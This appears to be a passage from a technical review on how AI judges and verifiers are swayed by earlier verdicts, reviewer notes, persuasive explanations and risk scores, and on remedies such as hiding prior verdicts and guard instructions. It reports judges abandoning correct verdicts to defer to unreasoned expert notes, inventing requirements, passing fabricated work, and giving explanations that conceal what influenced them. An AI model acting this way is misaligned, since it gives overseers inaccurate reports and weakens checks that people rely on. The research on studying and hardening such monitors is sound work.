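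Each judge first assessed every piece of work three times without a note, and the majority counted as its initial verdict. It then did three more assessments with a note in its instructions. The note stated that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. It gave no reasons. The main measure is

harmful flip rate = right verdicts that became wrong / all right initial verdicts.

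The table combines the five data sets, with about 980 pieces of work per judge.

| Judge | Accuracy without note | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 65% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 42% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 46% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 33% | 75% |

Brown and colleagues' headline figure of "up to 40%" matches the combined rate for Opus. Rates on single data sets varied more, from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs to 77% for Qwen3 on database tasks (36 of 47 verdicts). Sonnet had also made the repairs, so its 3% may partly reflect a preference for its own work.

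The note was false whenever the judge had been right, but deferring to it could still be reasonable. Under the rule a > p, a judge that is right about 75% of the time should defer to an expert who is right more often than that. But if the judge has checked for itself and its tools settle the question, its confidence should be far above 75%, and a note without reasons should rarely overturn its verdict.

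### Two hundred migrated records

In one database task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into an existing table. Without a reviewer's note, the judge counted the new rows, checked their ID numbers and the fields that had to be blank, and compared some records with the originals. It passed the work with 99% confidence.

In the other run, the prompt stated that an expert had verified that the agent had definitely not succeeded. The judge ran the same kinds of checks and found the same 200 rows. It then looked for something that would explain the expert's view and found nothing. It wrote that the database evidence "strongly indicates the migration was completed successfully", but it still judged the work a failure with 70% confidence, adding, "I defer to the expert's judgment".

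The judge's confidence in success fell from 99% to 30%, which cut the odds by a factor of 231. Under Bayes' rule, that drop is justified only if the expert was 231 times as likely to report failure after a failed migration as after a successful one. An expert equally accurate in both cases would have to be right 99.6% of the time. An expert who was right 95% of the time should have lowered the judge's confidence only to 84%. Stated confidence is a rough guide at best, but the judge also couldn't name a single faulty record.

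### Deference, invention and stopping early

Brown and colleagues had three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, sort each harmful flip into one of three types by comparing it with the judge's run without the note.

- Over-trust: the judge investigates much as before and reaches the right conclusion, then reverses its verdict to match the note.
- Hallucination: the judge invents a fact or a requirement to support the new verdict.
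- Under-investigation: the judge searches less thoroughly and stops at the first sign that the note is right.

The migration is a case of over-trust. In a case of hallucination, a judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed it for supposedly working in a backup folder instead of the correct one. The note was favourable in a case of under-investigation, where an agent was supposed to analyse a company's 300,024 employee records but made up a table of 12. Without a note, the judge queried the real table, found the discrepancy and rated the work 25% complete. With a note saying that the work met every requirement, the judge never ran that query and rated the work 95% complete.

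Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's, while the two open-weight judges had more of the other types. (The paper labels the Opus judge 4.7 in most places and 4.6 in this analysis.) Three people also classified 97 flips without seeing the models' labels. They labelled 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% as hallucination. The models had chosen hallucination almost three times as often, so they probably exaggerated how much the judges invented, but over-trust was the most common failure in both sets of labels.

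Some cases of over-trust are less clear than the migration. In one, an agent called a Chinese fiddle a "huqin", while the museum that owns it calls it an "erhu", which is one kind of huqin. The judge accepted the agent's answer without the reviewer's note but rejected it with the note. In a borderline case like this, an expert's opinion could reasonably matter, even if the expert gives no reasons.

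The two Claude judges flipped more often in longer runs (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23 with the number of turns), while the open-weight judges flipped less often (−0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen3). These correlations are weak, and the researchers didn't control how long a judge worked. Difficult cases may take more turns and also be easier to overturn. Finding evidence against the note may also lengthen a run, because the judge keeps searching for a way to reconcile the two, as in the migration.

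### Who wrote the note, and how firmly

To find out why a note influences Sonnet, Brown and colleagues asked it to check 138 failed pieces of work against a fixed list of seven or nine error types. The note claimed that the work contained the listed errors. They then measured how many error types Sonnet marked as present that it hadn't marked before.

Sonnet marked 80% of the remaining types when the note came from a domain expert, 62% when it had no source, 54% when it came from an automated checker and 38% when it came from an earlier AI judge. In notes from the automated checker, firm wording ("definitely") had almost three times the effect of "possibly". Notes that stated that the errors were present had two to three times the effect of notes that were worded as requests to check for them.

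Sonnet therefore ranked sources and wordings sensibly, but it gave all of them too much weight when it could examine the work itself. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary question answering, where wrong suggestions from highly credible people lowered the accuracy of even reasoning models.

A much weaker note, from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the work and thought the agent might not have finished, also had some effect. Judges lost 8% of their right verdicts when shown this note, compared with 26% when shown the expert's. Some of that 8% may be chance, because the experiment had no second set of runs without a note. If a judge gives the right verdict 80% of the time on some piece of work, a majority of three runs will be wrong about 10% of the time. Chance can't explain the much higher rates for the expert's note.

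The migration judge stated that it was deferring. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), however, two judges preferred text labelled as human-written to text labelled as AI-written, but almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations. A judge's explanation is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether an earlier verdict influenced its decision.

### When the note was right

The note always contradicted the judge, so it was correct whenever the judge had been wrong. It led Sonnet to correct 81 wrong verdicts but also to change 78 right verdicts to wrong ones. Opus corrected 150 and changed 287 right verdicts to wrong ones.

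In about a third of the corrections across the four judges, the judge made a useful new check. In one case, an agent had claimed a film was on a director's list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge's access to the list. Without the note, the judge assumed the claim was true. With a note saying the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the list, saw that the film wasn't on it and correctly failed the work. In another 38% of corrections, the judge reinterpreted evidence it already had. In the remaining 29%, it simply deferred and happened to be right.

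The problem with telling judges to disregard earlier verdicts is that a judge that ignored every note would avoid the harmful flips but also miss these corrections.

### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

An earlier verdict may also come with reasons. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the answer the same and added an explanation supporting it, which was either an ordinary justification, the chain of thought that had come with the answer, or an argument using deliberate persuasion techniques.

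The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average when they saw no explanation, but only 28.6% to 29.9% when they saw one. Explanations written to persuade worked no better than ordinary justifications. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had earlier called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added. When empty filler replaced the explanation, they accepted 10%, so rereading the question or random variation explains only a small part of the change.

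The judges also rejected fewer right answers. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general readiness to accept. Let W be the share of wrong answers it rejects, R the share of right answers it rejects, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

ability to discriminate = z(W) − z(R)

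threshold for acceptance = ½ [z(W) + z(R)], where a lower value means that the judge accepts more readily.

Adding the chain of thought lowered average W from 42.4% to 28.6% and average R from 23.3% to 11.7%. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a discrimination of 0.54 before and 0.63 after, while the threshold drops from −0.46 to −0.88. The chain of thought made the judges more lenient but changed little about how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy barely reflects this shift, falling by less than two points, because the extra right answers the judges accepted nearly offset the extra wrong ones.

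If a model can explain a wrong answer as well as a right one, the existence of an explanation has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should not change a judge's confidence in the answer. The explanation's content can still help a judge that checks each statement against the image. Two judges may have done this to some extent. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 28% of wrong answers without explanations and 34% to 39% with them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved slightly. On a separate set of images, though, explanations misled Luna too.

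The difficulty of the questions explains only part of the effect. On a set of easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly when asked directly, but persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

### Does the judge's verdict decide anything?

A judge's verdict may also have little effect on what the system does. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited a pipeline that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions in *Who Makes the Decision?* One model gives each transaction a risk score, an AI agent gathers evidence, and another agent retrieves financial regulations. A judge, Llama 3.1 8B, receives all of this and gives a verdict with citations. A further check cancels the judge's flag if the cited regulations don't support it. Separately, a fixed rule flags any transaction linked to a wallet with a risk score of at least 0.90.

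The researchers reran the final stages with every combination of the judge, the check and the rule switched on or off. They measured each component's contribution by its Shapley value, the average change in the probability of a flag when that component is added to the others. Over 120 cases, the probability of a flag was 0.587. The rule contributed +0.554 (about 94% of the total), the judge +0.119 and the check −0.087. All of the judge's contribution came from flagging lawful transactions, and the check cancelled most of those flags.

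The judge also anchored heavily on the risk score it was shown. On identical evidence, it flagged nothing when the researchers set the score to 0.1 or 0.3, and everything when they set it to 0.7 or 0.9. But these reversals changed the probability of a final flag by only about 0.04, because the rule and the check decided nearly every case.

Following the score made some sense on the Bitcoin data, because a language model can't interpret the anonymous numerical features and the model that produces the score is fairly accurate. The judge's prompt also included an instruction to match its verdict to the score's risk level. The failure is clearer on 28 invented cases with readable facts. When the score contradicted those facts, Llama 3.1 8B followed the score 96% of the time, compared with 16% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. A prompt that described the score as an uncertain estimate roughly halved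 the score's effect on the 8B model.

Hiding the score from the judge didn't remove its influence, because the agent that gathered the evidence had seen it. A simple classifier could distinguish lawful transactions with high scores from those with low scores using only features such as the number of wallet lookups and tool errors. The classifier reached 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

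The pipeline still produced a written justification citing regulations for each case, which a reader could easily mistake for the reason behind the decision. Chaughule and colleagues found something similar in OCR-APT, a system that detects cyberattacks. One model selects suspicious activity, and a language model writes a report about it. When they gave the language model 8 malicious and 18 harmless samples, it described all 26 as attacks. They used a small Llama model, and the original system's language model might have done better.

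### Borrowed verdicts and stubborn ones

Over-trust looks much like stubbornness because the judge has accurate and sufficient evidence, often states it correctly, and still gives a verdict that contradicts it. GPT-4V did the same when it quoted "POLICA" and accepted the police car claim anyway.

The migration judge gave up a correct verdict for someone else's wrong one. This harmful flip is closer to sycophancy than to stubbornness, in which a judge keeps its own wrong verdict. Making judges quicker to change their minds might reduce stubbornness but would make over-trust worse. Choice-supportive bias, which makes a model favor its own visible answer, could even help a judge resist a false note if it had written down its verdict first.

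The distinction matters less for the pipeline as a whole. If a first check wrongly fails a piece of work and a second judge defers to it, the pipeline has kept its initial verdict despite accurate evidence. In the industrial system, for example, GPT-4.1 corrected about half as many of the classifier's mistakes when it was shown the old label.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Many pipelines save money by having a cheap model check everything and a stronger one review what it flags. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows mathematically that the two checks' likelihood ratios multiply if their errors are independent, but that if the second check copies the first, its ratio falls to 1 and it adds no information.

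Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and each check flags 90% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. The first check flags 90 wrong outputs and 90 right ones. The table shows what remains after the second check reviews those 180.

| Second check | Wrong outputs still flagged | Right outputs still flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Copies the first half the time | 85.5 | 49.5 | 63% |
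| Always copies the first | 90 | 90 | 50% |

In the last case, the second check costs money and changes nothing, although a second "reviewed and confirmed" may make the flags look more trustworthy. In all three cases, the second check fails to find the 10 wrong outputs that the first check missed, because it never receives them.

Removing the first verdict from the prompt prevents direct copying, but two models can still make the same mistakes, for example by relying on the same outdated source. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a cheap judge with several language models. In one comparison, the language models repeated 242 of the cheap judge's 252 most confident errors, or 96%, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. A stronger model may add little if it fails on the same cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring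 this overlap directly, and argues that a judge adds most when it reads evidence that the model it is checking didn't use.

A pipeline can also count the first verdict twice. Suppose the first check's objection multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by 4, while the stronger judge's own evidence divides them by 3. Starting from even odds, the two together give odds of 4 to 3 that the output is wrong, or 57%. If the judge's verdict already reflects the objection and the pipeline combines the two again, the odds become 16 to 3, or 84%. The increase comes from counting the same objection twice, though it can look like strong agreement between two checks.

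Some pipelines forward only the cases that the first check can't settle. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), weaker judges pass a case on only when they abstain, and the three-stage versions needed the strongest model for fewer than 30% of the cases they decided. An abstention gives the next judge no verdict to copy, although it reveals that the case is difficult. However, the stronger judge never sees the weaker one's confident mistakes. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of systems that check whether citations are real, the first stage settled 882 of 1,119 entries and forwarded 237. The second stage could therefore change at most 21% of the verdicts, and any error among the other 882 was final.

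## Changing what the verifier sees and how it is asked

An earlier verdict can anchor a judge only if the judge sees it, so the most direct remedy is to leave it out of the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend this wherever the workflow allows. In their industrial system, GPT-4.1 corrected nearly twice as many of the old classifier's mistakes when the classifier's labels were hidden, at no extra cost.

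Replacing the judge is no substitute for changing the material it reads. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compared models judging their own answers with models judging as outsiders. Pass rates followed a similar pattern in both cases when the reasoning behind the answer was visible, and a different one when it was hidden.

### Checking a draft without looking at it

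Language models have used a version of this remedy on their own drafts since 2023. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model write a draft, write questions to test its facts, answer those questions, and then revise the draft. In one example, the draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, the model answered Chicago and dropped her from the revised list.

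The researchers varied how much the model could see while it answered its checking questions. In the "joint" form, it wrote the questions and answers together, with the draft in view. In the "two-step" form, it answered all the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The "factored" form also left out the draft, and it gave each question its own prompt so that the answers couldn't influence one another.

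The table shows results for Llama 65B, an early open model, on two sets of about 55 questions whose answers are lists of names. Precision is the share of listed names that are correct, and the other columns show the average number of correct and incorrect names per list.

| Method | Easier lists: precision | Right | Wrong | Harder lists: precision | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 0.59 | 2.95 | 12% | 0.55 | 4.05 |
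| Joint | 29% | 0.41 | 0.98 | 15% | 0.30 | 1.69 |
| Two-step | 36% | 0.38 | 0.68 | 21% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Factored | 32% | 0.38 | 0.79 | 22% | 0.52 | 1.52 |

(The last figure for the two-step form doesn't fit its precision of 21%, which implies about 1.9 wrong names per list.)

On the easier lists, hiding the draft mostly made the model drop more names, both right and wrong. The factored form, which hides the draft, removed 73% of the wrong names and 36% of the right ones, compared with 67% and 31% for the joint form. On the harder lists, hiding the draft helped the model tell right names from wrong ones. Both forms removed about 60% of the wrong names, but the joint form also removed 45% of the right ones, while the factored form removed only 5%. These percentages are rough because each set of drafts had about 30 right names.

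For n checking questions, the factored form needs n + 3 model calls instead of one, although the n calls that answer them can run in parallel. Another variant compares each answer with the draft in a separate prompt, which adds n more calls.

Hiding the draft stops the model from copying it, but the model still answers from the same stored knowledge, so it can make the same mistakes again. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a version that answers the questions from retrieved documents and searches again when its confidence is low. But its first attempt uses the same documents as the draft, so a misleading document can affect both.

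### Hiding the score from the judge in a pipeline

Chaughule and colleagues tried a "blind-first" order in their Bitcoin pipeline. They removed every risk score from the judge's prompt and ran the fixed wallet rule separately. A person then reviewed any case where the judge and the rule disagreed, or where the cited regulations didn't support the judge's flag. The table covers 80 lawful transactions, half with high risk scores and half with low ones, and 8 illicit transactions.

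| Judge | Score | Judge flags, lawful with high score | Judge flags, lawful with low score | Lawful cases a person sees | Illicit cases a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Visible | 86% | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Visible | 57% | 0% | 57% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hidden | 72% | 37% | 73% | 100% |

Without the score, Llama flagged everything, because the score had been its only way of separating the cases. Qwen's result is more useful. A person would see about four more of the eight illicit cases, but also about 13 more of the 80 lawful ones. With so few illicit cases, the benefit is uncertain.

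Even when Qwen couldn't see the scores, it flagged high-scoring lawful cases twice as often as low-scoring ones, because the agent that gathered its evidence had seen them. The scores had also influenced the search for regulations. On a set of invented cases, the pipeline's queries found 14% of the relevant clauses, while queries written from the facts of each case found 52%. The scores therefore need to be hidden from both the verifier and the agent that gathers its evidence.

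Hiding the model's first answer may carry a further risk. In Kumaran and colleagues' advice experiments, Gemma 3 12B lost too much confidence after an objection when its first answer was hidden. Hiding the advice as well removed the problem.

This suggests hiding every opinion from the model, asking for its confidence, and using ordinary code to combine that number with the advice. In the earlier example of a model with 80% confidence and an adviser with 70% accuracy, the code would keep the model's answer. The study didn't test this method, which works only if someone knows how accurate the adviser is.

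### Four remedies for a misleading note

Sometimes the judge needs information in a reviewer's note, so the note has to stay. Brown and colleagues tried four ways to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 rely less on the expert's note.

- The guard instruction is one line in the prompt. It warns that any earlier review may be unreliable or adversarial, and tells the judge to reach its own conclusion from the evidence.
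- The evidence checklist makes the judge work out the task's requirements and cite something it observed for each. It may pass the work only if it has evidence for all of them.
- The learned guide is a short set of rules drawn from the judge's past runs, such as matching every requirement to evidence and taking requirements literally.
- The sufficiency check is a second pass without tools. It reviews only "fail" verdicts and reverses any that don't cite a specific observed fault.

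As in the main experiment, the note always contradicted the judge's initial verdict. The first two columns of figures give the published results, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Remedy | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Discrimination | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 0.39 | – |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% | 0.47 | 42% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 0.12 | 15% |
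| Learned guide | 8% | 13% | 0.28 | 37% |
| Sufficiency check | 16% | 29% | 0.44 | 67% |

(Sonnet's rates in the main experiment were 11% and 33%, so it is safer to compare these rows with one another than with the earlier results.)

Discrimination measures how well the judge distinguishes notes it should follow from notes it should reject. It uses the signal detection formula from the tests of persuasive explanations, here z(wrong verdicts corrected) − z(right verdicts overturned). The guard instruction cut harmful flips by almost three quarters but raised discrimination only from 0.39 to 0.47. It worked mostly by making Sonnet less willing to follow any note, right or wrong. The checklist and the guide lowered discrimination.

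Whether that caution pays depends on the reviewer. Let q be the share of contradicting notes that are right, h the fall in the rate of harmful flips, and g the fall in the rate of corrections. A remedy then saves (1 − q)h verdicts and loses qg, so it helps when

q < h / (h + g).

For the guard instruction, this is 13 / (13 + 18), or 42%. In the experiment, only about a quarter of the notes were right, because Sonnet was right about 75% of the time by itself. A real expert who disagrees with the judge may well be right more than half the time, and the guard instruction would then lower accuracy.

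The sufficiency check has the highest break-even point but changed the least. On four of the five data sets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success did, so the check targets the more common error. It can't catch bad work that the judge passed because of a favourable note.

Brown and colleagues call these results an optimistic bound because they wrote the guard instruction and the guide knowing what kind of note the judge would face. They argue that a judge should credit a note only when its own investigation confirms it. In the main experiment, about a third of the corrections came from a useful new check. The same share here would be about 10% of wrong verdicts. The 12% still corrected under the guard instruction could therefore be close to ideal, or the judge could mostly have accepted notes that happened to be right without confirming them.

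A note's influence also depended on its position. It was strongest in the system prompt or a final user message, and roughly half as strong in the middle of the record of the agent's work. Moving notes to the middle takes no extra work, but it would presumably weaken good notes as well as bad ones.

### General warnings and specific ones

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a broader warning against anchoring, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. They told it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes, and added that "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment". They also tested an instruction to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. The table gives average scores for one summarising task.

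| Instruction | No earlier score | Earlier score shown | Drop | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.43 | – |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.46 | 6% |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.63 | 18% |

On this task, a higher earlier score normally led to a higher new one. The warning removed that link, but showing an earlier score still lowered the new one by as much as before. GPT-4.1 also gave higher scores with the warning, whether or not it was shown an earlier score, which raised the average above the acceptance mark of 4. Anyone who tested the warning only with an earlier score shown could easily have concluded that it worked.

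The same warning did better on the industrial labels. On the 219 cases that the old classifier had got right, showing GPT-4.1 a false label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the false label was shown. When GPT-4.1 saw the old label on cases the classifier had got wrong, the warning raised the number it corrected from 25 to 50. Step-by-step analysis also raised that number to 50, but it lowered accuracy on the 219 cases even when no label was shown.

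A warning may work better when it identifies a specific fault and the judge has something to check. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with RFCs, internet standards documents that are often replaced by newer ones. Each judge had to decide whether the RFC cited in an answer was still current. It saw the titles, dates and summaries of the cited RFC and a newer one, but the researchers had removed any sentence in the summaries saying that one replaced the other.

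In most conditions, the judges also received a line from an amendment record, which lists replaced documents and their replacements. With a complete record, they caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 outdated documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Record labelled unverified | Warning that the record has gaps |
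|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and a second random set of deletions gave similar results. Changing the line to the accurate wording "no replacement recorded" hardly helped. Labelling the record as unverified or warning about its gaps restored most of the catches that three of the four judges had lost.

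The false alarms also returned after the warning. Shah and colleagues included 48 older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. Without a record, Gemini wrongly objected to 6 of these and GPT-5.5 to 8. With the record, neither objected to any, but after the warning the counts went back to 6 and 8. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, and didn't weigh the two case by case.

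Even an ideal judge would raise some of those false alarms. If a record misses half of all replacements, it marks 50% of replaced documents and 100% of current ones as "in force", so the likelihood ratio is only 2. A judge that is 80% sure from the texts that a document is outdated should still be 67% sure after reading that line, so it should object. If the record misses only 1% of replacements, the ratio is 100 and the judge's confidence should fall to 4%. The judges knew from the warning that the record had gaps, but not how many, so they could not tell which response was right.

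The results for all 48 outdated citations also suggest that the judges still used the record a little. With the warning, Gemini caught 46, compared with 43 from the texts alone, and Claude caught 41, compared with 37. Neither raised more false alarms than it did with the texts alone. The differences are small, but they are in the direction expected if the judges combined the record with the texts.

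As an exploratory change, Shah and colleagues let the judges report that the record conflicted with the evidence instead of choosing a side. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 affected citations and for only one of the 48 documents that were still current. A pipeline could send those conflicts to a person. The other judges reported a conflict in three or fewer of the 24 cases, so the option helped little with them.

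### Reminders to look at the image

Lyu and colleagues tried a similar prompt on vision models whose reasoning began with a planted statement. Right after the statement, they added "Let me check this condition against the image." Recovery from false statements about photographs improved for all ten models, by 2 to 15 points.

The reminder also made models doubt true statements. The table shows averages across the ten models. All of them had answered these questions correctly when given the true statement without the reminder, so the third column gives the share of answers that the reminder appears to have made wrong. The last column gives the share of statements that must be false for the reminder to help overall.

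| Questions | Gain in recovery from false statements | Right answers lost after true statements | Break-even share of false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 7.9 points | 2.5% | 24% |
| Charts | 7.1 points | 10.7% | 60% |
| Mathematics | 2.1 points | 8.4% | 80% |

The averages combine very different results. On charts, the reminder raised InternVL3.5-8B's recovery by 25 points but caused it to lose 10% of its right answers. The reminder lowered Qwen3.6-35B's recovery by 14.5 points and caused it to lose a fifth of its right answers.

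These break-even points are probably too high. The researchers selected questions that the models had answered correctly with the true statement, so almost any change to the prompt would turn some right answers into wrong ones. Even the neutral sentence about examining the image carefully did this to 4% to 6% of them, so the reminder may have done no real harm on photographs.

Lyu and colleagues also increased two models' attention to the image as the models wrote, either doubling it throughout or strengthening it step by step. Recovery changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and the models still adopted 36% to 52% of the false statements about photographs. The extra computation is hard to justify for such a small change, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most closed models.

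### Keeping the belief outside the model

With a reminder or warning, the language model still weighs the evidence itself. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula instead. The system was built for simulated debates, where researchers want to know why an agent changed its position. A language model extracts the arguments from each message, another component scores their strength, and ordinary code calculates the agent's position. The agent then writes a reply that fits this position.

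The code adds up the arguments in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

L = sum of pᵢ × ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ)

p is +1 if an argument supports the claim and −1 if it opposes the claim, and s is the argument's strength from 0 to 1. The weight γ depends on when the argument arrived. Arguments present at the start get the "anchoring" setting a, and later ones get the "uptake" setting u. The probability of the claim is 1 / (1 + e^−L), which the system rescales to run from −1 to +1.

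Suppose a verifier is checking the claim that a news photograph shows Yemen in 2016. It starts with two supporting arguments, that the photograph resembles an older picture (strength 0.6) and that some posts repeat the claim (0.5). It then finds the photograph in a news agency's archive, listed under a different place and date (0.9).

With the paper's "open-minded" settings, u = 0.4 and a = 0.2, the starting odds are (1 + 0.6 × 0.2) × (1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.23, or 55%. The archive record divides them by 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.36, lowering them to 0.91, or 48%, so the verdict changes. With the "stubborn" settings, u = 0.1 and a = 0.8, the odds start at 2.07 (67%) and fall only to 1.90 (66%), so the verdict stays the same.

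A reader can see from this record why the verdict didn't change. The stubborn settings give the first arguments too much weight and the archive record too little, and the two errors appear as separate numbers. With an ordinary language model, both errors would look like the same unchanged answer, so a reader couldn't tell them apart.

The settings control how far the simulated agents move. In 15-round debates on compulsory voting, agents based on GPT-4o mini started at +0.93 on a scale from −1 to +1. They ended at +0.81 when u was 0.2 and at −0.49 when u was 1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this largely reflects the rule they chose. They also used the system to reconstruct how 2,495 people's opinions changed in online discussions. Its typical error on the same scale was 0.466, compared with 0.489 for assuming that nobody changed their mind.

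The formula would seriously underweight strong evidence if it were used for fact-checking. Even at u = 1, the strongest possible argument only doubles the odds. A tool that is right 90% of the time should multiply them by 9, and an archive record should often count for much more. The uptake setting can't correct this for strong arguments alone, because raising it also gives weak arguments more weight.

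The strength scores are also a problem because one of the system's two scoring methods is a model trained on people's ratings of argument quality. That model could score a polished forgery higher than a terse archive entry. The system also removes near-duplicate arguments by comparing their wording. This stops a repeated claim from counting twice, but it could also discard another independent source that reports the same fact in similar words.

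A verifier could keep the running record and replace 1 + su with a measured likelihood ratio for each kind of evidence. If archive records were 99 times as likely to contradict a false caption as a true one, the stubborn verifier's odds would fall from 2.07 to 0.02, and its confidence from 67% to 2%. Someone would first have to measure that ratio on captions known to be true or false, and do the same for every other tool the verifier uses.

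## Training verifiers to revise a wrong verdict

Reminding vision models to check the image made some of them doubt true statements as well as false ones. Lyu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples. They fine-tuned InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B on examples drawn from 750 questions and tested both models on another 750.

The recovery version learned from examples in which the reasoning begins with a false statement about the image, checks that statement against the image and reaches the right answer. A control version learned from the same questions, but the reasoning in its examples begins with a true statement. The table gives the share of right answers on questions that the original model could answer both unaided and with the true statement.

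| Model | Version | False statement | False statement after "Looking at the image" | True statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | Original | 61.1% | 43.8% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Control | 69.6% | 63.9% | 88.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Recovery | 88.4% | 87.3% | 96.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | Original | 70.3% | 54.8% | 100% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | Control | 58.8% | 57.2% | 75.5% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | Recovery | 85.2% | 82.8% | 93.5% |

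The control shows how much of the gain came from extra practice on similar questions. Practice alone improved InternVL by 8.5 points, and the recovery examples added another 18.8. MiMo got worse with practice alone.

The control versions also left many answers unfinished, which exaggerates the recovery versions' lead. After a false statement, the control versions ran out of space on 135 (InternVL) and 230 (MiMo) of the 750 questions, compared with 42 and 96 for the recovery versions. The recovery versions led by 11 and 14 points among finished answers, and by about 20 and 25 points when unfinished answers count as wrong.

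Every recovery example began with a false statement, so a model could have learned to contradict its opening sentence even when it was true. The test with true statements checks for this habit, which the test with false statements would not reveal. The last column shows little sign of it. The original models score 100% there because of how the questions were selected, so some decline was likely even without the habit. Across all 750 questions, InternVL's accuracy after a true statement rose from 81.5% to 89.2%, and MiMo's stayed at about 87%.

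The improvement carried over to "Looking at the image", a phrase absent from the training examples. This test differed little from training, since the false statement still came first and the questions came from the same three sources. Lyu and colleagues didn't test whether the training helps models correct their own mistakes.

### From altered evidence to missing evidence

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) trained verifiers on contrasting evidence in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. They collected Wikipedia edits that changed a fact, such as one that raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Annotators then wrote one claim that only the old sentence supported and another that only the new one supported. In the Prius example, the old sentence supported the claim that fewer than 5 million had been sold.

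Because the same claim appears with opposite verdicts, a verifier can't get both right from memory or from the claim's wording. A classifier trained on FEVER, the older set of Wikipedia claims, changed its verdict on 56% of the contrasting pairs. With the new examples added to its training, it changed its verdict on 86%.

Schuster and colleagues also had annotators invent alternative versions of Wikipedia sentences. For example, the verifier should accept the claim that a president honoured Tom Hanks when the evidence supports it, but reject it when an invented sentence contradicts it. This is good training in basing a verdict on the evidence provided, but it also trains the verifier to accept forged evidence.

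Deng and colleagues, whose test deleted evidence over several rounds, also delete evidence in their training method, REAL, but in a single round. REAL pairs each claim with two lists of sentences. Given the full list, the verifier should give the right verdict and cite the evidence. Given the list without the sentences that settle the claim, it should answer "not enough information". FEVER's annotators didn't mark every relevant sentence, so REAL also deletes any others that a majority of three language models identify.

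Training minimises this loss:

loss = −log P(right verdict and evidence | claim, all sentences) − log P("not enough information" | claim, remaining sentences)

Suppose a verifier assigns a probability of 95% to the right output when the evidence is present, but only 5% to "not enough information" when the evidence is missing. Using natural logarithms, its loss is 0.05 + 3.00 = 3.05. A verifier that assigns 90% to the right output in both cases has a loss of 0.21, so training favours it even though it is less confident when the evidence is present.

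The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, trained only on FEVER. "Kept" is the share of initial accuracy that remained after one deletion, so a lower figure means the model's verdicts depended more on the evidence.

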